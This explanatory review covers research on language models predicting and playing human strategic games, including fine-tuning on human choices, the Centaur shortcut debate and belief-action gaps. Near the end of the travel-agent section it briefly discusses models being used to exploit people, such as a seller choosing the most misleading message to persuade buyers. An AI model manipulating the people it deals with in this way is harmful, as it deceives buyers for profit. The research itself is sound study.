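A level-1 player, who assumes the other player chooses at random, expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B, which is almost a tie. A level-2 player notices that the other player never gets fewer points from C than from D and sometimes gets more. If the other player chooses C, B gives the level-2 player 34 points and A gives only 17.

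How often people choose B also depends on their errors. Under logistic quantal response, if players expect others to be as error-prone as themselves, the probabilities of choosing B at two values of the precision λ are:

| Player | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 52% | 57% |
| Level 2 | 65% | 98% |

### Letting noise and depth vary from game to game

Theories of this kind normally use the same level and the same λ for every game. Zhu and colleagues instead fed each game's eight payoffs into a neural network, which output the player's own λ, the λ the player expects the opponent to have, and the shares of players at levels 0 to 3 for that game. The quantal response formula then turned these values into a prediction. A second network predicted choices directly from the payoffs, without a theory, to show how accurate a prediction could be.

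The table shows results on held-out games, as reported in the study's preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). All the level-k and quantal response models in the table also allow for risk aversion.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every game | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Level 1, fixed noise | 0.0218 | 75% |
| Level 2, fixed noise | 0.0182 | 79% |
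| Quantal response equilibrium, fixed noise | 0.0183 | 79% |
| Level 2, noise varies by game | 0.0109 | 88% |
| Levels and noise vary by game | 0.0096 | 89% |
| Network without a theory | 0.0073 | 92% |

Equilibrium forecasts explain 22% of the variance, but their squared error is almost twice that of always predicting 50%. Both can be true because the variance explained here is a squared correlation, which doesn't penalize overconfidence. Shrinking the forecasts toward 50% by the best constant factor would reduce their squared error to about 0.07 and leave the variance explained at 22%.

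The network without a theory has little room for improvement, because with only 39 choices per problem, chance alone would give even a perfect forecast an error of about 0.004.

Most of the gain over the fixed theories comes from varying the noise. Varying the levels as well adds only one percentage point of variance explained. The models ranked much the same when Zhu and colleagues tested them on 500 new games with 1,008 other people, though these games were of the same kind.

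### What makes a game hard for people

A low λ means people often miss the better option, so Zhu and colleagues treated it as a sign of difficulty. They checked 18 features of the games and kept the seven that best predicted difficulty. Games were easier when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were harder when they required more steps of reasoning, when a player's payoffs varied widely, and when the two players' highest payoffs differed.

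Games were also harder when each option was better in a different situation. In the example, B gives 17 points more than A if the other player chooses C, and A gives 15 more than B if the other player chooses D. The gap between the options averages 16 points, but their average payoffs differ by only 1, which leaves 15 points of conflicting advantages. If one option always gave 20 points more than the other, the conflicting advantages would be zero.

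The seven features explain about a third of the variation in λ. Since Zhu and colleagues estimated λ from choices, it could also reflect other mistakes in the theory. But in the 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain when the features marked a game as harder. The correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24), but they support the idea that λ measures difficulty.

### Language models on the same kind of game

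*Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (April 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, tested twelve language models on more than 2,400 such games, apparently the same collection. The models read a description of each game and predicted what share of people chose each option. Larger models generally did better, but none matched a level-k quantal response model, which has only a few adjustable parameters. That model had an advantage if its parameters were fitted to human choices in similar games, as in Zhu and colleagues' study.

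The thesis then reports that fine-tuning four post-trained models on the human data made their predictions more accurate. Although the training concerned only predictions, it also changed how the models played the games themselves. The probabilities they assigned to the options moved closer both to people's choices and to equilibrium.

These two changes are compatible because people's choices in these games are also correlated with equilibrium. But the models became less confident in all games alike, regardless of the payoffs, so they had not learned to play each game as people do.

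### Why lower confidence can improve a score

Two invented games show how this can happen. The rules are the same for both players.

In the easy game, A always earns 20 points more than B, so in equilibrium everyone chooses A. In the hard game, A earns 30 points if the other player also chooses A and 20 otherwise, while B earns 40 points if the other player chooses A and only 5 otherwise. B is the better choice only if the other player is more than 60% likely to choose A, so in the mixed equilibrium each player chooses A 60% of the time. The hard game also has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, but the table uses the mixed one, as Shapira and colleagues did for games with several equilibria.

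Suppose 95% of people choose A in the easy game and 65% in the hard one. The errors are mean squared errors over the two games.

| Player | A in easy game | A in hard game | Error against people | Error against equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 98% | 98% | 0.055 | 0.072 |
| Model that is only less certain | 80% | 80% | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| Model that imitates people | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.003 |
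| Model that exploits people | 100% | 0% | 0.213 | 0.180 |

Lowering the model's confidence from 98% to 80% brings its predictions closer to both human play and equilibrium, although it still treats the two games identically. Its squared error rises by 0.02 in the easy game but falls by 0.09 in the hard one. The average improves because squared error penalizes large misses heavily.

Researchers can check for this by softening the original model's probabilities with a single number fitted to the training games. If the fine-tuned model predicts held-out games no better than the softened one, lower confidence is enough to explain the gain.

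A uniform correction can still be worth making. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play 144 two-by-two games without training them on human play. The choices of three models depended on differences in expected payoff about twice as strongly as people's did. Halving λ would correct this on average, while keeping the models more confident when one option paid much more. But the noise in people's choices also varies between games with similar payoff differences. In Zhu and colleagues' level-2 model, letting the noise vary by game reduced the squared error by 40%, which gives a rough idea of how much error a uniform correction would leave.

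Even without fine-tuning, a model can seem to adjust to a game's difficulty. As games became more complex, the same three models less often chose the action that game theory recommends, and the decline was nearly as steep as in people. When Ferraz and colleagues accounted for payoff differences, only Llama 3.1 still showed a clear decline. To test whether fine-tuning teaches a model which games people find hard, researchers therefore have to compare games with similar payoff differences.

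### Learning from simulated travelers

Persuasion games provide better evidence that training on human play can teach a model more than to be less confident. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a computer-controlled travel agent shows a traveler one of a hotel's seven reviews. The traveler earns a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one, while the agent earns a point whenever the traveler goes. Each game lasts ten rounds, so travelers can learn whether to trust the agent.

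One of the six agents always showed the best review. Another showed the best review of good hotels and the worst review of bad ones. The dataset covers 210 people who played against all six. Shapira and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the choices of 100 of these people, using records of either the other 110 or simulated travelers. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 played the travelers and were told, for example, to behave like an optimistic person.

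The table shows how often the best of these small networks predicted people's choices correctly, depending on its training data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 512 travelers played by Qwen-2-72B | 78.2% |
| 4,096 travelers played by Qwen-2-72B | 79.1% |
| 4,096 travelers played by Llama-3-8B | 71.9% |
| 4,096 travelers who reacted only to how positive the review was | 76.6% |
| Travelers played by Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on 110 people | 80.1% |

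The 512 Qwen travelers were already more useful for prediction than the records of 110 real people. But travelers played by Llama-3-8B led to worse predictions than travelers who ignored the agent's past behavior, and adding more Llama travelers didn't help.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on data from the 110 people raised its own accuracy in predicting people's choices from 74.7% to 79.6%. When the fine-tuned model played the travelers, the small network trained on its choices reached 80.1%. Lower confidence alone could not have produced Llama's own gain, because accuracy depends only on which option a model favors.

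In these experiments, networks trained only on simulated travelers were less well calibrated than those trained on people. When a network was trained on travelers simulated by the fine-tuned Llama, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.15. Adding the records of the 110 people to the training data reduced the gap to 0.08, while accuracy stayed at 80.1%. A researcher with a small human dataset can therefore use it twice, first to fine-tune the language model and then, combined with the simulated data, to train the network.

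The fine-tuned model seems to have learned, in part, how people react to the agent's past behavior. A person who has followed a glowing review to a bad hotel may distrust the next one. When Shapira and colleagues let the fine-tuned model see only the last one or two rounds, its simulated travelers became less useful for predicting people. Predictions were also better with sources of simulated play whose travelers reacted to the previous two rounds more as people did. But there were only seven sources, and most resembled people closely on this measure.

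The people in the test were new, but the six agents were the same as in training. Shapira and colleagues also tried a different set of persuasion games, in which a language model wrote the seller's messages. Networks trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than networks trained on 72 games with people, provided they could use at least four past rounds. This comparison favors simulated play because there were far more simulated games, but the ability to produce more games is also the practical advantage of simulation. The comparison did not include a language model fine-tuned on human play.

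### Imitation, exploitation or lower confidence?

A model trained on human play might imitate people, exploit their habits or only become less certain. The first two lead to different choices in the hard game above. If 65% of people choose A, a model that imitates them also chooses A 65% of the time. A model that exploits them always chooses B, which earns 27.75 points on average against such players, compared with 26.5 for A. A model that only becomes less certain moves toward 50% in either game, whatever people do.

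The evidence for imitation comes mostly from familiar tasks. The fine-tuned Llama simulated travelers well enough to improve predictions of real ones. GPT-4o reproduced students' answers in the 11–20 game after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on those answers, and Centaur's simulated players scored about as well as people in the horizon task. But in the Princeton thesis, where models trained on predictions then played the games themselves, training mainly made their choices less confident.

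None of these results shows a model exploiting people. Fine-tuning rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did, not for beating them. To exploit people, the model would also have to work out a best response to its prediction. It may do this without any training, as Gemini seemed to in the inspection game when prompted to predict its opponent's move first.

Models also imitate different behavior depending on whose choices they learn from. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices derived from economic theory, so their training did not aim to make the model act like people.

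Zhu and colleagues' dataset records both players' choices in every game, so researchers could test directly for exploitation by calculating what a fine-tuned model's choices would earn against the human players. In the two invented games, a model whose only change is that it is less certain earns 3.6 points less than before in the easy game and about 0.2 more in the hard one. A model that exploits people earns more in both. Scores for similarity to people would not show this gain, because the exploiting model has by far the largest error in the table.

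In persuasion games, a seller could exploit buyers by using a good model of them to choose the most misleading message. Shapira and colleagues warn that others could misuse their methods. Of their six agents, the one that always showed the best review was the most profitable against both people and travelers simulated by language models. A seller could therefore have found the best of these six strategies by testing them on language models alone, even without a good model of buyers.

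## Do fine-tuned models learn how people decide or only patterns in the data?

Models fine-tuned on human decisions learn both, in proportions that vary a lot between experiments. Their predictions clearly depend on the options and outcomes that people saw. But in some experiments, including those on gambles, much of their accuracy comes from people's tendency to repeat their choices, which a model can use without any information about the options.

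Suppose a participant presses the same key as last time on 90% of trials. A forecaster who can't see the options, and gives a repeat a 90% chance every time, has a log loss of

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

which is less than half the 0.69 of a coin flip. But this forecaster knows nothing about the participant's first choice and will miss every switch that a change in payoffs causes.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspect a shortcut of this kind in Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments. In its strongest form, the objection is that for Centaur

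p(next choice | earlier choices, task) = p(next choice | earlier choices)

where "task" stands for everything else in the prompt: the instructions, the options and the outcomes. If this were true, deleting the task would not make Centaur's predictions any worse.

### Deleting the task

Xie and Zhu deleted the task from two experiments and kept people's choices. In one experiment, people had searched for high rewards among 30 options. In the other, they had used several cues to make judgments on a nine-point scale, and the deletion left little more than a list of numbers. Centaur still predicted people better than specialized psychological models did. In other experiments, Xie and Zhu kept the task but deleted the earlier choices, and Centaur did worse than the specialized models.

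The second result is weaker evidence than the first that fine-tuned models fail to learn how people decide. In one of these experiments, people chose between products with expert ratings, and a person's earlier choices show which rule they follow. Even a forecaster who understood the task perfectly would predict less accurately without those earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with three altered prompts on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the key presses remained. It did best with the original prompt on every task, so it was using some of what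 they removed.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, because a model that did would have followed the prompt's order to answer J every time. But the rest of the prompt recorded the choices of a person who had clearly received no such order and kept pressing other keys. Centaur was trained to predict such a person's choices, and the best way to do that is to ignore the order. Its first answer would be a fairer test, because no recorded choices contradict the order at that point.

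Beating a specialized model can also mean very little. In one of the four tasks, people learn which trees grow well in which garden. The specialized model's log loss on this task is 0.91, worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, says that four tasks shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider research program.

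### Masking what people saw

Oh and Gobet tested the objection on many more experiments, mainly with eight of their own small models. They compared the full prompt with three reduced versions. The first had no instructions. The second also replaced the details of options and outcomes with phrases such as "some points", but kept the layout of each trial. The third kept only the choices and a note of which answers were possible. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived:

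retention = (chance loss − loss with reduced prompt) / (chance loss − loss with full prompt)

A retention of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Across 27 experiments, average retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with only the choices. Masking the content accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop from 1 to −0.26 (75.7%, before rounding). This refutes the strong form of the objection as a general account of these models, as well as a weaker version in which the models rely on the layout of each trial and ignore its content.

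The small loss from deleting instructions doesn't show that the models can't understand them, because a record of what each choice earned, and what the other choice would have earned, reveals most of the rules.

However, the averages hide large differences. The table shows the log loss that Oh and Gobet measured for Centaur in six experiments, next to published results for the specialized models.

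| Experiment | Full prompt | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only | Specialized model | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC18 gambles | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| choices13k gambles | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Searching among 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judging from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
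| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Products with expert ratings | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Centaur's accuracy on the products depends entirely on the content, but the critics are largely right about gambles. Given only a list of key presses, Centaur keeps about half of its advantage over chance in choices13k and about four-fifths in CPC18, and it still predicts people better than prospect theory does on both sets.

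The median retention across the 27 experiments, calculated from Oh and Gobet's figures for Centaur, is about 0.5 with the content masked and 0.24 with only the choices. The means are negative because Centaur did far worse than chance in five experiments. In one planning task, masking raised its log loss from 0.48 to 1.18.

Missing information alone can't explain scores below chance, since a forecaster with no information can score at chance by assigning equal probabilities. The reduced prompts must also have misled the models, which had never trained on text like "some points". In two experiments, the models predicted better when the trials contained only the choices than when they also contained placeholders. Oh and Gobet's test therefore shows that the models use the content, but it may exaggerate how much their predictions depend on it. Training a new model on the choices alone would give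 a better estimate of how much can be predicted from them.

### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also put each person's earlier trials into 50 random orders and measured how much the prediction for a later trial changed. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out of three objects. The sets of objects were independent of one another and there was no feedback, so the order carried no information, and the fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed. In the other, 1,295 people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so the order did carry information, and the predictions changed with it.

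This is weaker evidence than the masking test. It covers only two experiments, and it measures whether predictions change, not whether they get worse. A model could also pass by learning a separate shortcut for each experiment, relying on order where it helps prediction and ignoring it elsewhere. Oh and Gobet accept that the models exploit statistical regularities but argue that these regularities reflect the structure of the tasks.

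### Predicting the next choice or playing a whole session

In all of these tests, the model predicts a real person's next choice from the record of their earlier ones. To simulate a person, a model has to continue from its own choices instead. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model that predicts the next choice well may still simulate people poorly.

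They use a task with two slot machines and 100 trials. The first machine pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after trial 50. Suppose a person plays the first machine until trial 55 and then switches for good. A forecaster that always predicts the person will repeat their last choice is wrong only once, at the switch. But a player who starts on the first machine and always repeats their own last choice never switches, and wins about 50 times, compared with about 77 for the person. The forecaster never has to work out when to switch, because it sees the person's actual choice before making its next prediction.

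Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the task better than the post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but adapted less well to the swap in odds when it played by itself. People normally switch a few trials after the odds change, but Centaur never switched in some sessions and went back and forth as if at random in others. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning formula rather than people, so the prediction result provides little evidence about human behavior.

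The problem may arise because Centaur was trained only on records that people produced. When it plays, a few accidental repeats in its own record can make that record look like one from a person who always repeats, so Centaur predicts more repeats.

Namazova and colleagues also used human data from the horizon task, which was part of Centaur's training. People explore more when they have six free choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model did, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's simulated players scored about as many points as people, so a realistic average score evidently doesn't guarantee realistic behavior.

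The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not trained on. In this test, people work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and adjust when the rule changes. A specialized model fitted to data from other participants in the same experiment was better than Centaur at predicting choices and at playing. Centaur too often kept using a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and too often abandoned a rule that was right.

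Centaur also lacks basic human limits. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make it behave in ways no person would. Bowers's examples include recalling 256 digits and responding within a millisecond, as O'Grady (2025) reports for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*.

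How much these failures matter depends on what is being predicted. A shop predicting a regular customer's next purchase already has that customer's record, so the model only has to predict one step. If a researcher wants to know how strangers will play ten rounds of a new game, there is no record and the model has to generate one.

### A measure of predictability

Even a model that passed all these tests might not explain human decisions. Oh and Gobet don't regard their models as theories of the mind, because the models don't include a mechanism for how people choose. They recommend using the models to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any prediction could reach given that people are partly inconsistent. A theory that predicts much less accurately than the model is missing something systematic.

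This works only if the model and the theory have the same information. In choices13k, Centaur's log loss is 0.23 lower than that of prospect theory. But Centaur can get 0.10 of that from the key presses alone, so not all of the gap should count as a failure of prospect theory to describe attitudes to risk. The model's score is also only a minimum for how predictable people are, because a better model might predict them more accurately. Oh and Gobet trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiments in the training data.

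Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, are more skeptical, though they report no new experiment. They point out that serious theories of memory rule out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. A model like Centaur could learn to predict data with that pattern just as well as real data, so its success doesn't show which features of its predictions are distinctively human. They also ask what anyone would learn about the mind if Centaur's predictions failed, since the fault could lie in the training data, the method or any of 70 billion parameters.

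*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) compares Centaur to someone who reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and guesses how it continues. On this view, Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments. That limits what it can contribute as a theory, but guessing how an experiment continues is what forecasting requires. Such a model can also help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues, for example, used Centaur's predictions to improve a simple formula for the product choices.

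### Is there a human correction that models can't produce?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that the gap between models and people in games is structural:

human choice = rational baseline + δ

model choice = rational baseline

The correction δ is what people do differently because they can't carry out the full calculation. In the ultimatum game, for example, a purely self-interested player would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the money. According to Teo, models don't face this limit in famous games because they retrieve the solution from their training text. Teo also says that neither fine-tuning nor describing a person in the prompt has closed the gap between models and people.

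Some of the evidence that Teo cites contradicts the second equation. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. The rational baseline is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. Teo lets the baseline vary from game to game and even allows it to be level-k or quantal response, which makes the claim harder to refute but less informative.

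The gains from fine-tuning are a bigger problem for the argument, because they show that the models learned at least part of the correction. In the product experiment, fine-tuning lowered the log loss of Oh and Gobet's smallest Qwen model from 0.49 to 0.09. Repetition can't explain that gain, since the key presses alone are useless there. In gambles, fine-tuned models also did better than GPT-4o would if its answers were made less confident. In persuasion games, fine-tuning raised accuracy, which lower confidence alone can't do.

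Teo argues that δ varies predictably with the situation, for instance with whether the opponent is a named individual or an anonymous crowd, and so isn't random noise. This suggests that fine-tuned models could learn δ, because a model can learn anything that varies predictably with the text of its prompt, given enough examples.

Teo could reply that a model which imitates human errors is still copying patterns, rather than making errors because a calculation is hard. This difference may matter for a theory of the mind, but it doesn't limit how well a model can forecast. Teo's stronger point is that a model's errors may differ from people's in unfamiliar games. One proposed test is to describe the same new game in at least five ways. Teo expects people's choices to stay much the same, while a model that imitates its training text would change its choices with the wording.

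### When the model has read the results

A model's training text may include the published results of a famous experiment, a problem known as leakage. If the text also includes the game's theoretical solution, it can make the model's forecast better or worse. In the beauty contest, a model that reproduces the equilibrium predicts guesses near zero, while one that reproduces the averages from published experiments predicts well but would fail if the game were changed.

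Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning only partly controls for memorization. Both versions were pretrained on the same text, but fine-tuning may make the model better at using results it memorized. The data used to train and test Centaur are also public, so newer models may have been trained on the choices of participants that researchers hold out for testing.

Teo recommends checking, before the test, that a game's payoffs and names don't appear in major public collections of training text. This search is useful, but it can miss translations and paraphrases, and it can't cover the private text that developers also train on. Newly invented games are safer, and a model can't have read the results if researchers collect them after its training has ended. Drawing the games at random from a large family, as Manning and Horton did, also stops researchers from picking games that suit the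 model. Once researchers publish people's choices, however, the games become a weaker test for later models.

A model can still use the repetition shortcut in new games, because people repeat their earlier choices there too. Researchers can rule it out by testing the model on each person's first choice, when there is nothing to repeat. Each of Manning and Horton's random games was new, and nearly everyone made only one choice, so the model had few earlier choices to copy.

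## Does a better prediction of people change the model's own moves?

A better prediction of people changes a model's moves only if a different move is best under the new prediction and the model acts on that prediction. In some games the best move is the same whatever people do, and in others models predict their counterpart correctly but don't use the prediction to choose a move.

### When a better prediction pays

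An accurate prediction is valuable in the 11–20 game. With the 20-shekel bonus for undercutting the counterpart by exactly one, a request of r earns, on average,

r + 20 × (the probability that the counterpart asks for r + 1)

If the counterpart plays the equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average, so a player who expects equilibrium play has no reason to prefer one of them over another. Against the Tel Aviv students' actual choices, some requests earn more than others. The table shows the average earnings of each request against equilibrium play and against the students in the three versions of the game.

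| Request | Equilibrium play, basic | Students, basic | Students, cycle | Students, costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 19 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| 18 | 20.0 | 20.4 | **27.4** | **25.0** |
| 17 | 20.0 | **23.0** | 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| 15 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 17.8 |

In the basic game, 30% of the students asked for 18, so a request of 17 earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average.

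GPT-4, which asked for 19 every time in Gao and colleagues' tests, would earn 20.2 shekels against these students. A model that played the equilibrium mixture or imitated the students perfectly would earn 20.3, so imitation adds almost nothing. To earn nearly 3 shekels more than GPT-4, a model has to predict the students' choices and pick the best response to them.

The prediction doesn't have to be very precise. Asking for 17 earns more on average than asking for 16 unless the share of people asking for 17 exceeds the share asking for 18 by more than 5 percentage points. Among the 108 students the difference was 2 points, and chance could easily change it by 7 or 8, so 16 might be the better request against another class. Even so, asking for 16 instead of 17 against these students loses only 0.6 shekels on average. A player loses more by carrying a prediction over to the wrong game, since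 asking for 17 in the cycle version, because it was best in the basic game, earns 21.4 shekels instead of 27.4.

### When it changes nothing

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no prediction changes which move earns the most. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used a version in which both players earn 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other nothing. When the counterpart cooperates with probability p, defecting earns

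(10p + 5(1 − p)) − 8p = 5 − 3p

more points than cooperating. This is always at least 2. If a model lowers its forecast of cooperation from 90% to 40%, the advantage of defecting grows from 2.3 points to 3.8, but the best move stays the same.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because the counterpart may respond to earlier moves. If the counterpart doesn't respond, a model that predicts its moves accurately has reason to act selfishly. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. That earns 95 points if the counterpart defects in the first round, compared with 72 for always cooperating.

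A player needs no forecast in the two-player beauty contest either, because the lower number wins and so zero can never lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave two versions of this contest to 72 students. Only 16 chose zero in at least one version, and six of them chose it in both. Noticing that the lower number wins would have helped the other students, and the language models that missed this argument, more than a better forecast of their opponents would have.

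In other games the best move does depend on the counterpart, but a correction may be too small to change it. In the invented hard game from earlier, for example, B is the better choice whenever the other player is more than 60% likely to choose A. A model that corrects its forecast from 98% to 65% is much better calibrated, but B is still its best response. The correction cuts B's advantage from 9.5 points to 1.25, so a model that chooses more consistently when the payoff difference is larger would choose B less consistently.

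### From prediction to move

A model may not change its move even when its prediction favors a different one. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers test language models' understanding of other minds, measures the ability to predict a partner separately from the ability to adapt to one. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could predict its partner but did not adapt. In Akata and colleagues' version of the game, players score only if they choose the same option, with 10 points for the player who prefers it and 7 for the other.

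GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and it earned 50 points. Taking turns would have earned it 85. Yet when Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it was only observing the game.

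Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, and it began alternating in the fifth round. They tested this prompt with 195 people, who played ten rounds of each game against either the ordinary or the predict-first version of GPT-4. The participants knew that the other player might be a human or an AI. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the predict-first version and scored more points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not change significantly. People were also more likely to think that the predict-first version was human.

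This is good evidence that a prediction can change how GPT-4 plays with real people, but Akata and colleagues did not correct the prediction. Their prompt contained no data on human behavior and only made GPT-4 use a prediction it could already produce. The prompt also let GPT-4 reason before answering, whereas the ordinary version had to answer immediately, so some of the gain may have come from reasoning in general rather than from the prediction.

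Newer models can also fail to use information they encode about a counterpart. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B. In one set of games, the models repeatedly chose between two options against a program that picked each of its options with a fixed probability. Sobotka and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to estimate this probability from the model's internal activity just before it moved. They then calculated how much the model would have earned by choosing the best option given that estimate.

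The best response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That count includes very small gains, since a model that chooses the right option 99% of the time still earns slightly less than one that always chooses it, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play earned only 34% of the possible gain over random play, while acting on the probe's estimate would have earned about 97%.

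It is less clear that the models held these estimates as beliefs. For this task, a formula trained directly on the information in the prompt came close to the probe's accuracy, so the probe may have done little more than count the program's past moves. But the models would also have played better had they acted on their own stated estimates. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best option more than 90% probability when it was called A, but much less when it was called B.

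Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's estimates into the prompt. This changed the models' moves considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. Giving a model an accurate forecast of people may therefore not be enough to improve its play, though none of the opponents in the study were people. More capable models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

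A new one-shot game has no past moves to count, so a player has to work out what the counterpart stands to gain. Ferraz and colleagues looked for this information in the final layer of four open-weight models while the models played 144 such games. They could read from each model's activity which option favored the model itself, but they did no better than chance at reading which option favored the counterpart. Three of the models also played roughly like level-1 players, who treat the counterpart's choice as random.

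If a model chooses its moves this way, correcting its predictions of people could leave its play unchanged. But the failure to find the counterpart's incentive doesn't prove that the models ignored it. A linear formula applied to the last layer can miss information that a model stores in another form or uses in earlier layers. Ferraz and colleagues also could not read the counterpart's incentive from the activity of the fourth model, GPT-OSS, even though it reasons before it answers and played more like a level-2 player, which normally requires considering the counterpart's payoffs.

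### People, other AIs and copies

Models can choose very different moves depending on whether the prompt describes their opponents as people or AIs. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the beauty contest, where the target is two-thirds of the average number chosen. The prompts described the opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times.

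Twenty-one of the 28 models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and zero in both AI versions. The table gives median guesses for six of the models. Its last column shows the human average that would make each model's guess against humans exactly right in a large group.

| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs "like you" | Implied human average |
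|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Groups of people usually average between 20 and 35 in this game, so the best guess against them is between about 13 and 23. Most of these models already guessed in that range, so a better prediction of people would reduce the 20-point difference only slightly. It would lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's guess and raise GPT-4.1 nano's, which would create a difference between humans and AIs that neither model showed before.

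The rest of the difference depends on what the models expect of other AIs, which data on people can't correct. Those expectations also seem to be wrong. Across all 28 models in Kim's results, the mean guess against other AIs is about 8.6, so the winning target would be about 5.8. Without the seven models that made no clear distinction, the target would still be about 3. The 12 models that typically guessed zero would therefore have overestimated how rational the others were.

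Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware and rank themselves above other AIs and humans in rationality. Within this game, there is strong evidence that the models rank humans below AIs, but only weak evidence that they see themselves as different from other AIs. For 13 of the 21 models, the median guess was the same against other AIs as against AIs "like you", and the average difference was about 1 point. Adjusting to a description of the opponents also doesn't require self-awareness, since models in Alekseenko and colleagues' experiment guessed lower against game theorists than against students. The opponents in Kim's prompts were hypothetical.

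Preferences matter little in a beauty contest, where the only aim is to win, but they matter a great deal in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a model values each of the counterpart's points at w times one of its own. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the benefit of cooperating instead of defecting is

p(8w − 2) + (1 − p)(5w − 5)

where p is again the probability that the counterpart cooperates. At w = 0.5, cooperating is better if p is above about 56%. At w = 0, defecting is always better, and at w = 1 it never is.

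Suppose the model gives people's points a weight of 0.5 and other AIs' points no weight. If it predicts that 70% of people will cooperate, it cooperates with people and defects against AIs. If a correction lowers that forecast to 60%, the model still treats them differently, but at 40% it defects against both. A model that gave people's points the same weight as its own would have no reason to defect against people at any forecast. An instruction to cooperate with customers could also make a model cooperate with them whatever the forecast, without changing its weights on points.

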